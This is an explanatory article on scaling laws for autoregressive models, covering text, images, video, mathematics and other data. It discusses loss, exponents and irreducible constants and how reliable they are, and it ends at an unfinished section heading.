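# Scaling laws for autoregressive models of images, video and mathematics, and what they imply about data efficiency

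## Scaling laws and what was known from text

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers fit the formulas to many small training runs and extrapolate to estimate how a large run will perform before paying for it. The best-known laws concern language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of a text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) applied the method to images, video and mathematical problems, and reported that one family of curves fits them all. They took their quantities, units and much of their procedure from work on text.

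### Scoring a prediction

An autoregressive model works through a sequence in order, at each position assigning a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. A token is the unit into which a program called a tokeniser cuts the data; in English text it is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that relates the tokens of a sequence to one another. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a mask inside the network keeps later tokens out of the calculation. Without the mask, the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

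A tokeniser might split the sentence "The cat sat down" into four tokens. A model might give "The" a probability of 0.10 as the first word, "cat" 0.01 after "The", "sat" 0.20 after "The cat", and "down" 0.25 after "The cat sat". The probability of the sentence is the product of these, 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Such products shrink towards zero as sequences get longer, so researchers add the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives 2.303 + 4.605 + 1.609 + 1.386 = 9.903. Dividing by four gives the model's cross-entropy loss on this sentence, 2.48 nats per token. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

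A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, while a loss of 2.48 nats corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of 8.4%, roughly an even choice among twelve candidates. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8 nats. In the example, "cat" contributes the most to the loss, 4.605 of the 9.903 nats, because the model gave it the lowest probability.

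Researchers report the average loss per token over a large body of text that the model was not trained on. This average depends on the tokeniser as well as the model. If another tokeniser split the same sentence into eight tokens instead of four, and the model still gave the whole sentence a probability of one in 20,000, the loss per token would halve even though the model predicted the sentence no better.

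### Size, data and compute

The size of a model is its number of parameters, N, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In the standard Transformer design, N is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of their width, so 48 layers of width 1,600 make roughly 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, out of this count because the trends were cleaner without them.

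D is the number of training tokens. If the model sees each token only once, D is also the size of the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues used a collection of web pages containing about 16 billion words, which their tokeniser turned into 23 billion tokens.

C stands for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. It follows approximately from the other two:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the network uses each of its N parameters in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to lower the loss, takes about twice as many, 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. This approximation ignores part of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with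 the length of the sequence and which Kaplan and colleagues judged to be small for their models.

Such numbers are unwieldy, so the 2020 papers counted compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine performs in 24 hours at 10^15 operations per second. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 1.4 petaflop-days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop-days.

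### Power laws and exponents

A power law for compute has the form

L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C₀ a fitted constant and α the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log C₀ − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why scaling plots use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. If the runs fall on a line, a researcher can extend the line to budgets that nobody has yet spent.

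For text, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, provided that each budget goes to a model of the best size. A tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. Each further tenfold increase takes another 11% off what remains. With their fitted constant, 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days, the formula gives these values:

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent probability per correct token |
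|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 18.7% |

Returns to compute diminish steeply. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute if the exponent is 0.05, and about a thousand (2^10) times as much if it is 0.1. Small differences between exponents therefore matter a great deal, and they are one of the main things to compare between text and other kinds of data.

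A pure power law cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that loss falls towards zero, and no model can predict text perfectly when writers have real choices about what comes next. Kaplan and colleagues expected their curves to level off, and calculated that their fits for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. Henighan and colleagues added a constant to the formula to account for the levelling-off. This constant is an irreducible loss that more scale does not remove. The exponent in such a fit describes only the part of the loss above the constant, so a figure like "11% per tenfold increase" would apply to that part rather than to the total loss.

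Nobody derived these formulas from first principles. Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a solid theory first among their caveats, and added that without one it is hard to tell when the laws can be trusted.

### The first result for text: larger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other quantities did not limit performance. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The proportions of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

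Since C is about 6ND, a developer with ten times the compute can train a model ten times larger on the same data, the same model on ten times the data, or anything in between. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 5.4 times larger and train on 1.9 times as many tokens. With a thousand times the compute, these factors rise to about 155 and 6.5.

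"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that larger models reached a given loss after fewer tokens, and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." With the same compute, a large model stopped early could therefore outperform a small one trained to convergence. By the paper's calculation, the most compute-efficient run stops while the loss is still about 10% above its converged value.

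The models of the next two years fit that advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, or 1.1 per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 per parameter.

### The second result: model and data together

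Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that all of these models were too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways, one of which compares models of different sizes at equal compute. The estimates agreed fairly well, with the best model size growing as C to a power between 0.46 and 0.50 and the number of tokens as C to a power between 0.50 and 0.54. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so a thousand times the compute means roughly 32 times the parameters and 32 times the tokens, compared with 155 and 6.5 times in the earlier study. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to how the earlier study had set its learning rates.

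They project that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 1 trillion on 21.2 trillion. The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these projections. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations (about 6,700 petaflop-days), this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

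Hoffmann and colleagues then built almost exactly that model as a test. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. The comparison is persuasive evidence that earlier models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. It is weaker evidence for the exact ratio, because it rests on two large runs with nothing in between, a limitation that Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged. They also estimated the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with one family of models, one tokeniser and one mixture of data, and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that the best ratio may differ for others.

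Both results are now historical, though they remain the field's usual points of reference. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* and found that the median dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter at sizes of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and on 210 at sizes of 10 to 100 billion. Developers deliberately exceed 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best ratio rises far above 20 once the compute budget includes drawing many answers from the model.

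### Beyond text

Scaling laws found on one body of text generally held on others. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages not used in training. The loss on these texts fell in parallel with the loss on the original source, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. There were also hints that power laws extended beyond text. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, report that Hestness and colleagues had earlier found them in translation, image classification and speech recognition as well as in language modelling, with exponents that depended strongly on the task.

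Still, text is an unusual kind of data. People write it to convey something, and a tokeniser groups it into units of about four characters before the model processes it. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, by contrast, are largely redundant, and a computer program can generate unlimited mathematical exercises. If the data changed, the line might stay straight but have a different slope, or the slope might stay the same while the best split between model size and data shifted. Kaplan and colleagues said they did not know which of their findings depended on the structure of language. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data for other kinds of data, but tested only text and code. These studies left open whether the regularities are specific to text or hold for learning from any data.

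## The 2020 experiments on images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues studied this question by changing the data and keeping almost everything else the same. They trained decoder-only Transformers, the same kind of next-token predictor as GPT-3, on images, video clips, mathematics problems and captioned images, then fitted one formula to all the results.

### One design for many kinds of data

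The models for images, video and mathematics were essentially identical except for their maximum sequence length. There were seven sizes, and the smallest had 4 layers of width 32, or about 12,300 parameters. Each step up doubled both depth and width, which multiplied the number of parameters by eight. The largest had 256 layers of width 2,048 and 3.2 billion parameters, although the team did not train it on every kind of data. The models for captioned images were shaped more like language models and had between 98,000 and 680 million parameters. For text, the team reused results from the GPT-3 models, the largest of which is more than 50 times the size of any model in the other experiments.

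The images came from YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million pictures from the web. The team shrank them to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and read the pixels row by row. Each pixel became three tokens, one each for its red, green and blue values (0 to 255), so an 8×8 image became 192 tokens and a 32×32 image became 3,072.

At 64×64 pixels, where the same method would give 12,288 tokens per image, the team used VQ codes instead. A separately trained compressor replaces each small patch of the image with an entry from a fixed list, called a codebook, and the Transformer predicts which entry comes next. One compressor produced a 16×16 grid of codes (256 tokens, from a codebook of 4,096 entries), and another produced a 32×32 grid (1,024 tokens, from a codebook of 1,024 entries).

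The video data was about 100 hours of footage from the web, in roughly 700,000 clips. The 16×16 compressor encoded each frame, and a sequence of 16 frames made 4,096 tokens. A program generated the mathematics problems. The models read them one character at a time, and only the answers counted towards the loss. Each captioned example combined a 32×32 image with 128 tokens of text. To save compute, the image and video models used sparse attention, in which each position attends to only some of the earlier ones.

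Every model trained for at least 250,000 steps. At 128 images per step, that is 32 million images, about a third of the collection, so an image model could complete the minimum run without repeating an image, and the pixel fits mostly don't come from heavily repeated data. The video models took 128 clips per step and went through their much smaller collection about 45 times, so the video fits do come from heavily repeated data.

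### The curve and its constants

The formula is a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the model size N, the training compute C or, in a few experiments, the dataset size D. L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as x grows, with exponent α. The constant x₀ is the scale at which the reducible loss equals 1 nat per token.

For 32×32 images and compute in petaflop-days, the fitted curve is L = 2.21 + (3.6 × 10⁻⁹ / C)^0.10, where the second term is the reducible loss. At 1 petaflop-day the reducible loss is 0.14, for a total loss of 2.35 nats per token. At 100 petaflop-days it is 0.09 and the total is 2.30. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 37% but the total by only about 2%.

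To fit loss against model size, the team trained each model as close to convergence as they could and used the lowest test loss it reached. To fit loss against compute, they overlaid all the models' learning curves, found the lowest loss that any model had reached at each amount of compute, and fitted a curve that stays below this frontier. They considered the compute fits the better guide to the irreducible loss because the largest models had not fully converged, which could distort the model-size fits.

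| Data | L∞, from N | N₀ (parameters) | α for N | L∞, from C | C₀ (petaflop-days) | α for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (GPT-3 models) | none fitted | 1.47 × 10¹⁴ | 0.070 | none fitted | 3.47 × 10⁸ | 0.048 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.12 | 80 | 0.24 | 3.13 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.19 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 280 | 0.22 | 2.64 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.20 | 63 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 |
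| Images, 16×16 VQ codes | 3.99 | 2.7 × 10⁴ | 0.13 | 4.09 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.11 |
| Images, 32×32 VQ codes | 3.07 | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 0.14 | 3.17 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 |
| Video, 16 frames of 16×16 VQ codes | 1.01 | 3.7 × 10⁴ | 0.24 | 0.95 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 |
| Mathematics, problems harder than those in training | 0.28 | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 |
| Text-to-image models, image tokens | 2.0 | 5.1 × 10³ | 0.16 | 1.93 (image and text) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 |
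| Text-to-image models, text tokens | none fitted | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 0.037 | | | |
| Image-to-text models, image tokens | 2.0 | 5.5 × 10³ | 0.15 | 1.97 (image and text) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 |
| Image-to-text models, text tokens | none fitted | 7.0 × 10⁸ | 0.039 | | | |

All losses are in nats per token. For the captioned images, the team fitted compute only to the combined loss on image and text.

The two estimates of L∞ give a rough check on the procedure. They agree to within 0.01 nats for images made of pixels and to within 0.1 for VQ codes. For mathematics they differ by a factor of two, which makes that row the least reliable of those with a constant. Henighan and colleagues suspected that weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that they used only for mathematics, had bent the compute curve, since it tends to hurt performance early in training and help later.

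### What it takes to halve the reducible loss

The exponents are easier to compare as multiples of compute. To halve the reducible loss, x must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α), wherever on the curve the model starts.

| Data | α for C | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Reducible loss at 1 petaflop-day | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times | 0.03 | 1% |
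| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.16 | 76 times | 0.06 | 2% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,000 times | 0.14 | 6% |
| Video | 0.14 | 140 times | 0.22 | 19% |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 60 times | 0.15 | 52% |

The factors are sensitive to rounding in the exponents. The value of 0.10 for 32×32 images could be rounded from anything between 0.095 and 0.105, which puts the true factor between about 740 and 1,500. Starting from 1 petaflop-day, halving the reducible loss lowers the total loss by about a quarter for mathematics but by only about half a percent for 8×8 images, where almost all of the loss is irreducible.

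The same calculation gives a factor of 1.9 million for text. This factor isn't comparable with the one for images, so it doesn't show that text is thousands of times harder to improve on. The text curve has no constant, because the loss had not levelled off enough for the team to estimate one, even with the largest GPT-3 models. Its exponent of 0.048 therefore describes the fall in total loss, while the exponents for images, video and mathematics describe the fall in reducible loss alone.

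Leaving out the constant can greatly change the fitted exponent. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. For 32×32 images at 1 petaflop-day, the slope is 0.10 × 6%, or about 0.006. A pure power law fitted to the image data around that point would have an exponent far below the one for text.

Later work on text also finds that the exponent depends on whether the fitted curve includes a constant. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.044 for one set of language models without a constant, and 0.065 for the same runs with a fitted constant of about 0.99 nats. At these exponents, halving the total loss takes 7 million times the compute, while halving the reducible loss, the part above the constant, takes 43,000 times. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which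 studies text and random walks on graphs, warns that omitting the constant can easily make exponents too low by more than a factor of two. The 2020 table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking text against the other kinds of data.

### What carried over between kinds of data

The most general finding was the shape of the curve, a power law plus a constant. It described the average loss on every kind of data for which the team could estimate the constant, and it held for individual examples too. A smooth average does not guarantee this, since it can hide many abrupt changes that happen at different scales. Henighan and colleagues measured every model's loss on each of a thousand 32×32-pixel test images. As the models grew, the losses on nearly all the images they plotted individually followed the curve. So did the percentiles of the losses, from the easiest 1% of images to the hardest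 1%. A quick look at single passages of text showed the same pattern.

As image models grew from 100,000 to 400 million parameters, the loss improved most on colourful, complicated scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white pictures and those with a plain background.

When the team tested the YFCC100M models on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs, the loss again followed a power law plus a constant in model size. Models with the same loss on YFCC100M had about the same loss on ImageNet, whatever their size. The best model size for a given compute budget C grew roughly as C^0.7 for every kind of data studied.

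Other regularities known from text did not always transfer. In text, the loss falls with position in the sequence along a power law plus a constant, as the model gains more context. The loss for video behaved similarly from frame to frame. In images, the loss was highest for the first pixels and for those near the centre, so it did not decline steadily with position as a power law would require.

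The best network shape also differed between types of data. Models for images and mathematics did best with a width about 5 times their number of layers. For text, the best ratio was at least ten times higher, though Kaplan and colleagues had found that it hardly affected the performance of language models. A developer who copied the shape of a good language model would therefore have built an image model that was too wide and too shallow.

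The smallest models, with about 10,000 parameters, did worse than the trend predicts on video and on images larger than 8×8 pixels. Henighan and colleagues suggested that such models struggle to keep track of positions in a sequence of 3,072 or 4,096 tokens, which is a quarter to a third of their number of parameters. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that the same models stayed on the trend for 8×8 images, which have only 192 tokens.

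The mathematics results were the least regular. The team left two types of probability problem out of the main trends because larger models overfitted on them and had a higher loss than some smaller ones. The loss on the training problems also followed the curve less closely than the loss on the test problems. There are far fewer distinct easy problems than hard ones, so a model trains on the easy ones repeatedly and can memorise them.

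### Is it the right curve?

The main evidence in the 2020 paper comes from its plots. Once the constant is subtracted from the loss, the points for each kind of data lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, even where the reducible loss is very small. This is suggestive, but the team chose the constant to make the fit as good as possible, and the curves for model size use three constants to describe at most seven models for images, video and mathematics. For low-resolution images, as for text, the extrapolated curves for compute and for data eventually cross, so at least one of these trends must break down by then.

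Prediction is a harder test: fit the curve to small runs, then see whether it passes through larger ones. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, ran such tests on a wide range of published results, using a more flexible formula:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The quantity y is a loss or an error rate, and x is the scale. The product runs over the breaks, which are places where the line on a logarithmic plot bends from one slope to another. For each break, dᵢ is its location, cᵢ is the change in slope and fᵢ is how gradual the bend is. With no breaks, the formula reduces to that of Henighan and colleagues. Adding one break raises the number of constants from three to six.

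Caballero and colleagues refitted the 2020 video results, using the frontier of loss against compute. They fitted a curve with one break to the smaller runs and reported that it accurately predicted the larger runs they had held back. This shows that such a curve can describe the video data, but not that the break is needed, because they gave no error figure for video and did not compare their curve with a simpler one without a break.

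They did run that comparison for language models, using training dataset size as the scale. When predicting the loss of five models, a pure power law missed the held-out points by roughly 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a constant accounted for nearly all of the improvement, cutting the error to between 0.03% and 0.17%, and the broken law brought it to between 0.04% and 0.10%. The broken law's extra flexibility helped more in machine translation, where it reduced errors of 1% to 6% to between 0.1% and 1.7%. It helped most in predicting performance on tasks. Across 72 image classification tests, the broken law predicted best in 69% of cases and the power law plus constant in 4%.

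The 2020 formula therefore looks like a good approximation for a model's loss on the kind of data it trained on, but a poor default for task scores. Even for loss, a single exponent may not fit a wide enough range of scales. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits a broken power law to the text runs, with an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. The familiar value near 0.05 may then be an average of faster improvement at small scale and slower improvement at large scale, which would make extrapolations from small runs too optimistic.

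No current method of curve fitting, however flexible its formula, can predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest run so far. Caballero and colleagues trained small Transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at around 415 training examples. They could predict what came after it only when their fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data from 415 examples upwards, practically at the break itself.

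### Images predicted scale by scale

The experiments in the 2020 paper all processed images row by row, from the top left to the bottom right. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, tested whether power laws hold for a different order. Their method, VAR, encodes an image as a series of grids of VQ codes, from a single code for the whole picture to a fine grid. The Transformer predicts each grid from all the coarser ones, filling in the codes within a grid in parallel. It produces a 256×256-pixel image in ten steps.

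They trained 12 models, with 18 million to 2 billion parameters, on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet for 200 to 350 passes. The test loss averaged over all the grids fell with an exponent of 0.20 for model size and 0.16 for compute. For the finest grid alone, the exponents were 0.23 and 0.13. The compute trend for the average loss held over six orders of magnitude, and the correlations between the logarithms of scale and loss were about −0.99 or stronger.

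These exponents fall within or near the range that Henighan and colleagues found for images. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the VAR equations contain no constant term. Tian and colleagues describe their L as a reducible loss at one point, without giving a value for the irreducible part, but elsewhere call it the test loss. It is therefore unclear whether the exponent of 0.16 is comparable with those for pixels or, like the one for text, describes something else.

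They also fitted power laws to the share of codes that the model predicts wrongly, with exponents of only 0.010 to 0.016 for model size. At that rate, a model 100 times larger makes 5% to 7% fewer errors. Almost any gently falling curve looks straight over such a small change, so the high correlations for the error rate are weak evidence that it follows a power law. The loss results are stronger evidence that scaling laws do not depend on reading an image row by row.

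### Speech, molecules and proteins

Since 2025, researchers have fitted similar curves to autoregressive models of several other kinds of data. In Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, 64 models of speech mixed with text gave L = 3.169 + 215,886/N^0.684 + 4,750/D^0.439, a version of the formula with separate terms for model size (N) and data (D). With the best split between the two, this implies a compute exponent of about 0.27, steeper than any in the 2020 table, although the runs covered only a hundredfold range of compute. *OWLS* (2025) fits a power law plus a constant to the loss in speech recognition and translation, and finds that the rate of wrongly transcribed words also follows a power law. For chemical structures written as strings of characters, *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports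 a power law in compute that levels off. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) finds power laws for the best model size and amount of data on patient records. The protein results show most clearly why an exponent should not be read as a property of the data alone. Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, trained matched models on the same protein sequences in two encodings. The compute exponent nearly doubled, from 0.020 with one token per amino acid to 0.038 with tokens from a learned encoder, which also carry information about the surrounding sequence. Both fits omit the constant, and the learned tokens draw on a large protein model trained beforehand, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

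## What the constant and the exponent say about the data

Henighan and colleagues interpreted the constant in their formula as an estimate of how unpredictable the data is, and the power-law term as an estimate of how much a model still has to learn about it. They offered no theory of the exponent, but other researchers have tried to derive it from measurable properties of the data.

### Entropy plus error

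Let P(x) be the true probability of an image x, meaning how often the process behind the dataset produces it, and let Q(x) be the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss on that image is ln(1/Q(x)), which splits into two parts:

ln(1/Q(x)) = ln(1/P(x)) + ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Averaging over images drawn from P gives

L = S(P) + D_KL(P‖Q)

S(P) is the entropy of the data, the loss of a model whose probabilities exactly match the true ones. D_KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P.

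Suppose a pixel is dark in 80% of images and light in the other 20%, and nothing else in the data helps to predict it. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.500 nats, which is the entropy. A model that assigns 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.592 nats. The difference of 0.092 nats is the KL divergence, which is the only part of the loss that training can remove.

The fitted curve also has one part that stays fixed and one that shrinks towards zero, so Henighan and colleagues took the irreducible loss as an estimate of the entropy and the reducible loss as an estimate of the KL divergence. This assumes that a Transformer given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, would reproduce the data distribution exactly. If it still got some probabilities wrong, which no finite set of training runs can rule out, the constant would include the remaining KL divergence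 and overstate the entropy.

If the assumption holds, a loss curve that looks flat can hide a KL divergence that is still falling steadily.

### The distance to a perfect model

This interpretation is easier to understand for whole images than for single tokens. The following values are the loss per token from the fits to compute, multiplied by the number of tokens in an image.

| Images | Estimated entropy (nats per image) | Reducible loss at 1 petaflop-day (nats per image) | Compute to reach 1 nat per image (petaflop-days) |
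|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 pixels | 602 | 6.5 | 1.9 × 10⁴ |
| 16×16 pixels | 2,026 | 43 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 32×32 pixels | 6,806 | 440 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 64×64 pixels as 16×16 VQ codes | 1,047 | 53 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 64×64 pixels as 32×32 VQ codes | 3,246 | 220 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |

For 8×8 images, Henighan and colleagues printed 1.9 × 10³ petaflop-days in the last column, which would imply a reducible loss of about 4 nats at 1 petaflop-day. Their per-token fit, multiplied by 192 tokens, gives 1.9 × 10⁴ petaflop-days and 6.5 nats. The printed values match the per-token fits in every other row, so this one is probably too low by a factor of ten.

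Entropy also sets a limit on compression. An 8×8 image takes up 192 bytes uncompressed, and 602 nats is about 109 bytes, so on this estimate no lossless method could store such images in fewer than about 109 bytes on average. The reducible loss is the extra space that a compressor built on the model would use beyond that limit.

At 8×8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters come within a few nats of the estimated entropy, and Henighan and colleagues suggested that they may be nearly perfect models of these tiny images. At 32×32 pixels, the gap from the estimated entropy at 1 petaflop-day of compute is 440 nats, which means the model gives a typical image a probability about 10¹⁹¹ times too low.

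Narrowing the gap to 1 nat would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even narrowing it to 10 nats would take several billion times as much compute as Grok 4. The required compute grows about a millionfold between 8×8 and 16×16 pixels, and by a factor of about 10¹⁶ between 16×16 and 32×32. Henighan and colleagues concluded that the required compute rises as a steep power of the resolution, or even exponentially.

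The exact figure is unreliable. Rounding in the exponent alone leaves it anywhere between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ petaflop-days, and it assumes that the curve holds far beyond any feasible training run. But no plausible correction would bring the compute down to a feasible amount, so scaling up these Transformers will not produce a perfect model of realistic photographs. Henighan and colleagues pointed out that practical uses probably don't need one.

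### How far to trust the constant

Henighan and colleagues fitted the loss against both dataset size and compute. The two fits should level off at the same entropy, which provides one good consistency check. The constants were 599 and 602 nats per image for 8×8 images, and 2,013 and 2,023 for 16×16 images.

These pairs differ by only about half a percent. However, a difference of 3 nats is nearly half of the 6.5 nats between an 8×8 model at 1 petaflop-day and the estimated entropy. The remaining distance to a perfect model is therefore much less certain than the entropy itself. Both fits also use the same kind of Transformer and the same images, so any structure that these models cannot learn would raise both constants together, and the check would not reveal it.

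Some support comes from text of known complexity. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained Transformers on real web text and on three simplified imitations of it, then used the fitted constants as rough estimates of entropy. The constant was 5.40 nats per token for the simplest imitation, in which each token depended only on the one before. It was 4.04 for text generated by a one-layer Transformer, 3.81 for text from a two-layer Transformer, and 3.18 for real text. The constant should fall in this order if it tracks entropy, because richer structure makes the next token easier to predict. The order is only weak evidence that any single value is accurate.

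For VQ codes, the fits to model size and to compute differ by 0.1 nats per token, which is 26 nats per image for the coarser codes and 102 for the finer ones. In both cases this is about half of the reducible loss at 1 petaflop-day.

These disagreements arise because the constant is an extrapolation. Over a limited range of scales, a slightly lower constant combined with a slightly smaller exponent gives almost the same curve. When the formula has separate terms for model size and data, the usual fitting procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), searches from 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps only the fit with the smallest error. Other fits may be almost as good. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports that nearly all of its fitted values changed with the range of runs included.

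The constants in a scaling law can easily be wrong, even in a well-known study. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed data from the plots in the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues and repeated one of its three analyses, the one that fits a formula with a constant. The published values did not fit the reconstructed data. The confidence intervals reported for those values were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to an optimiser that stopped too early and to rounding in the published values. Their corrected fit agreed with the other two analyses, so the study's advice on model size still held.

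The constant also depends on the model. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives 1.82 nats per token for a refit of the Chinchilla data, and 2.80 for two-layer Transformers that see at most 100 tokens of context. The texts and tokenisers differ, which accounts for some of the gap. But the loss of a shallow model with a short context will level off above the entropy of any text with longer-range structure, and the fitted constant will include that excess.

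The constant also depends on how the images are encoded. The estimated entropy of a 64×64 image is 1,047 or 3,246 nats, depending on the VQ codes, compared with 6,806 nats for the same pictures at 32×32 pixels. A larger picture cannot contain less information than a shrunken copy, so the VQ compression has discarded detail, and the constant describes the codes rather than the original images. *When Worse is Better* (2024) treats this as a design choice, since fewer tokens per image or a smaller codebook lower the irreducible loss and make the codes easier to model but the picture less faithful.

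Mathematics looks like a counterexample to reading the constant as the entropy of the data. The question determines the answer, so the answer's entropy given the question is zero, yet the fitted constants are 0.14 nats per token for the compute trend and 0.28 for the model-size trend. A constant of 0.28 would mean that even an infinitely large model gave the correct next character a probability of about 76%. Henighan and colleagues acknowledged that the entropy should be zero here and that the loss has a somewhat different meaning.

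Henighan and colleagues made these fits on problems harder than those in training, which may be part of the explanation. A model that matches its training distribution perfectly can still be wrong about another one, and the constant then includes a KL divergence between the two distributions. They wrote down this extra term when they tested their image models on ImageNet. The mathematics results therefore don't refute the reading for data like the training data, but they do show that a good fit with a positive constant doesn't prove there is randomness in the data.

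### The exponent as a dimension

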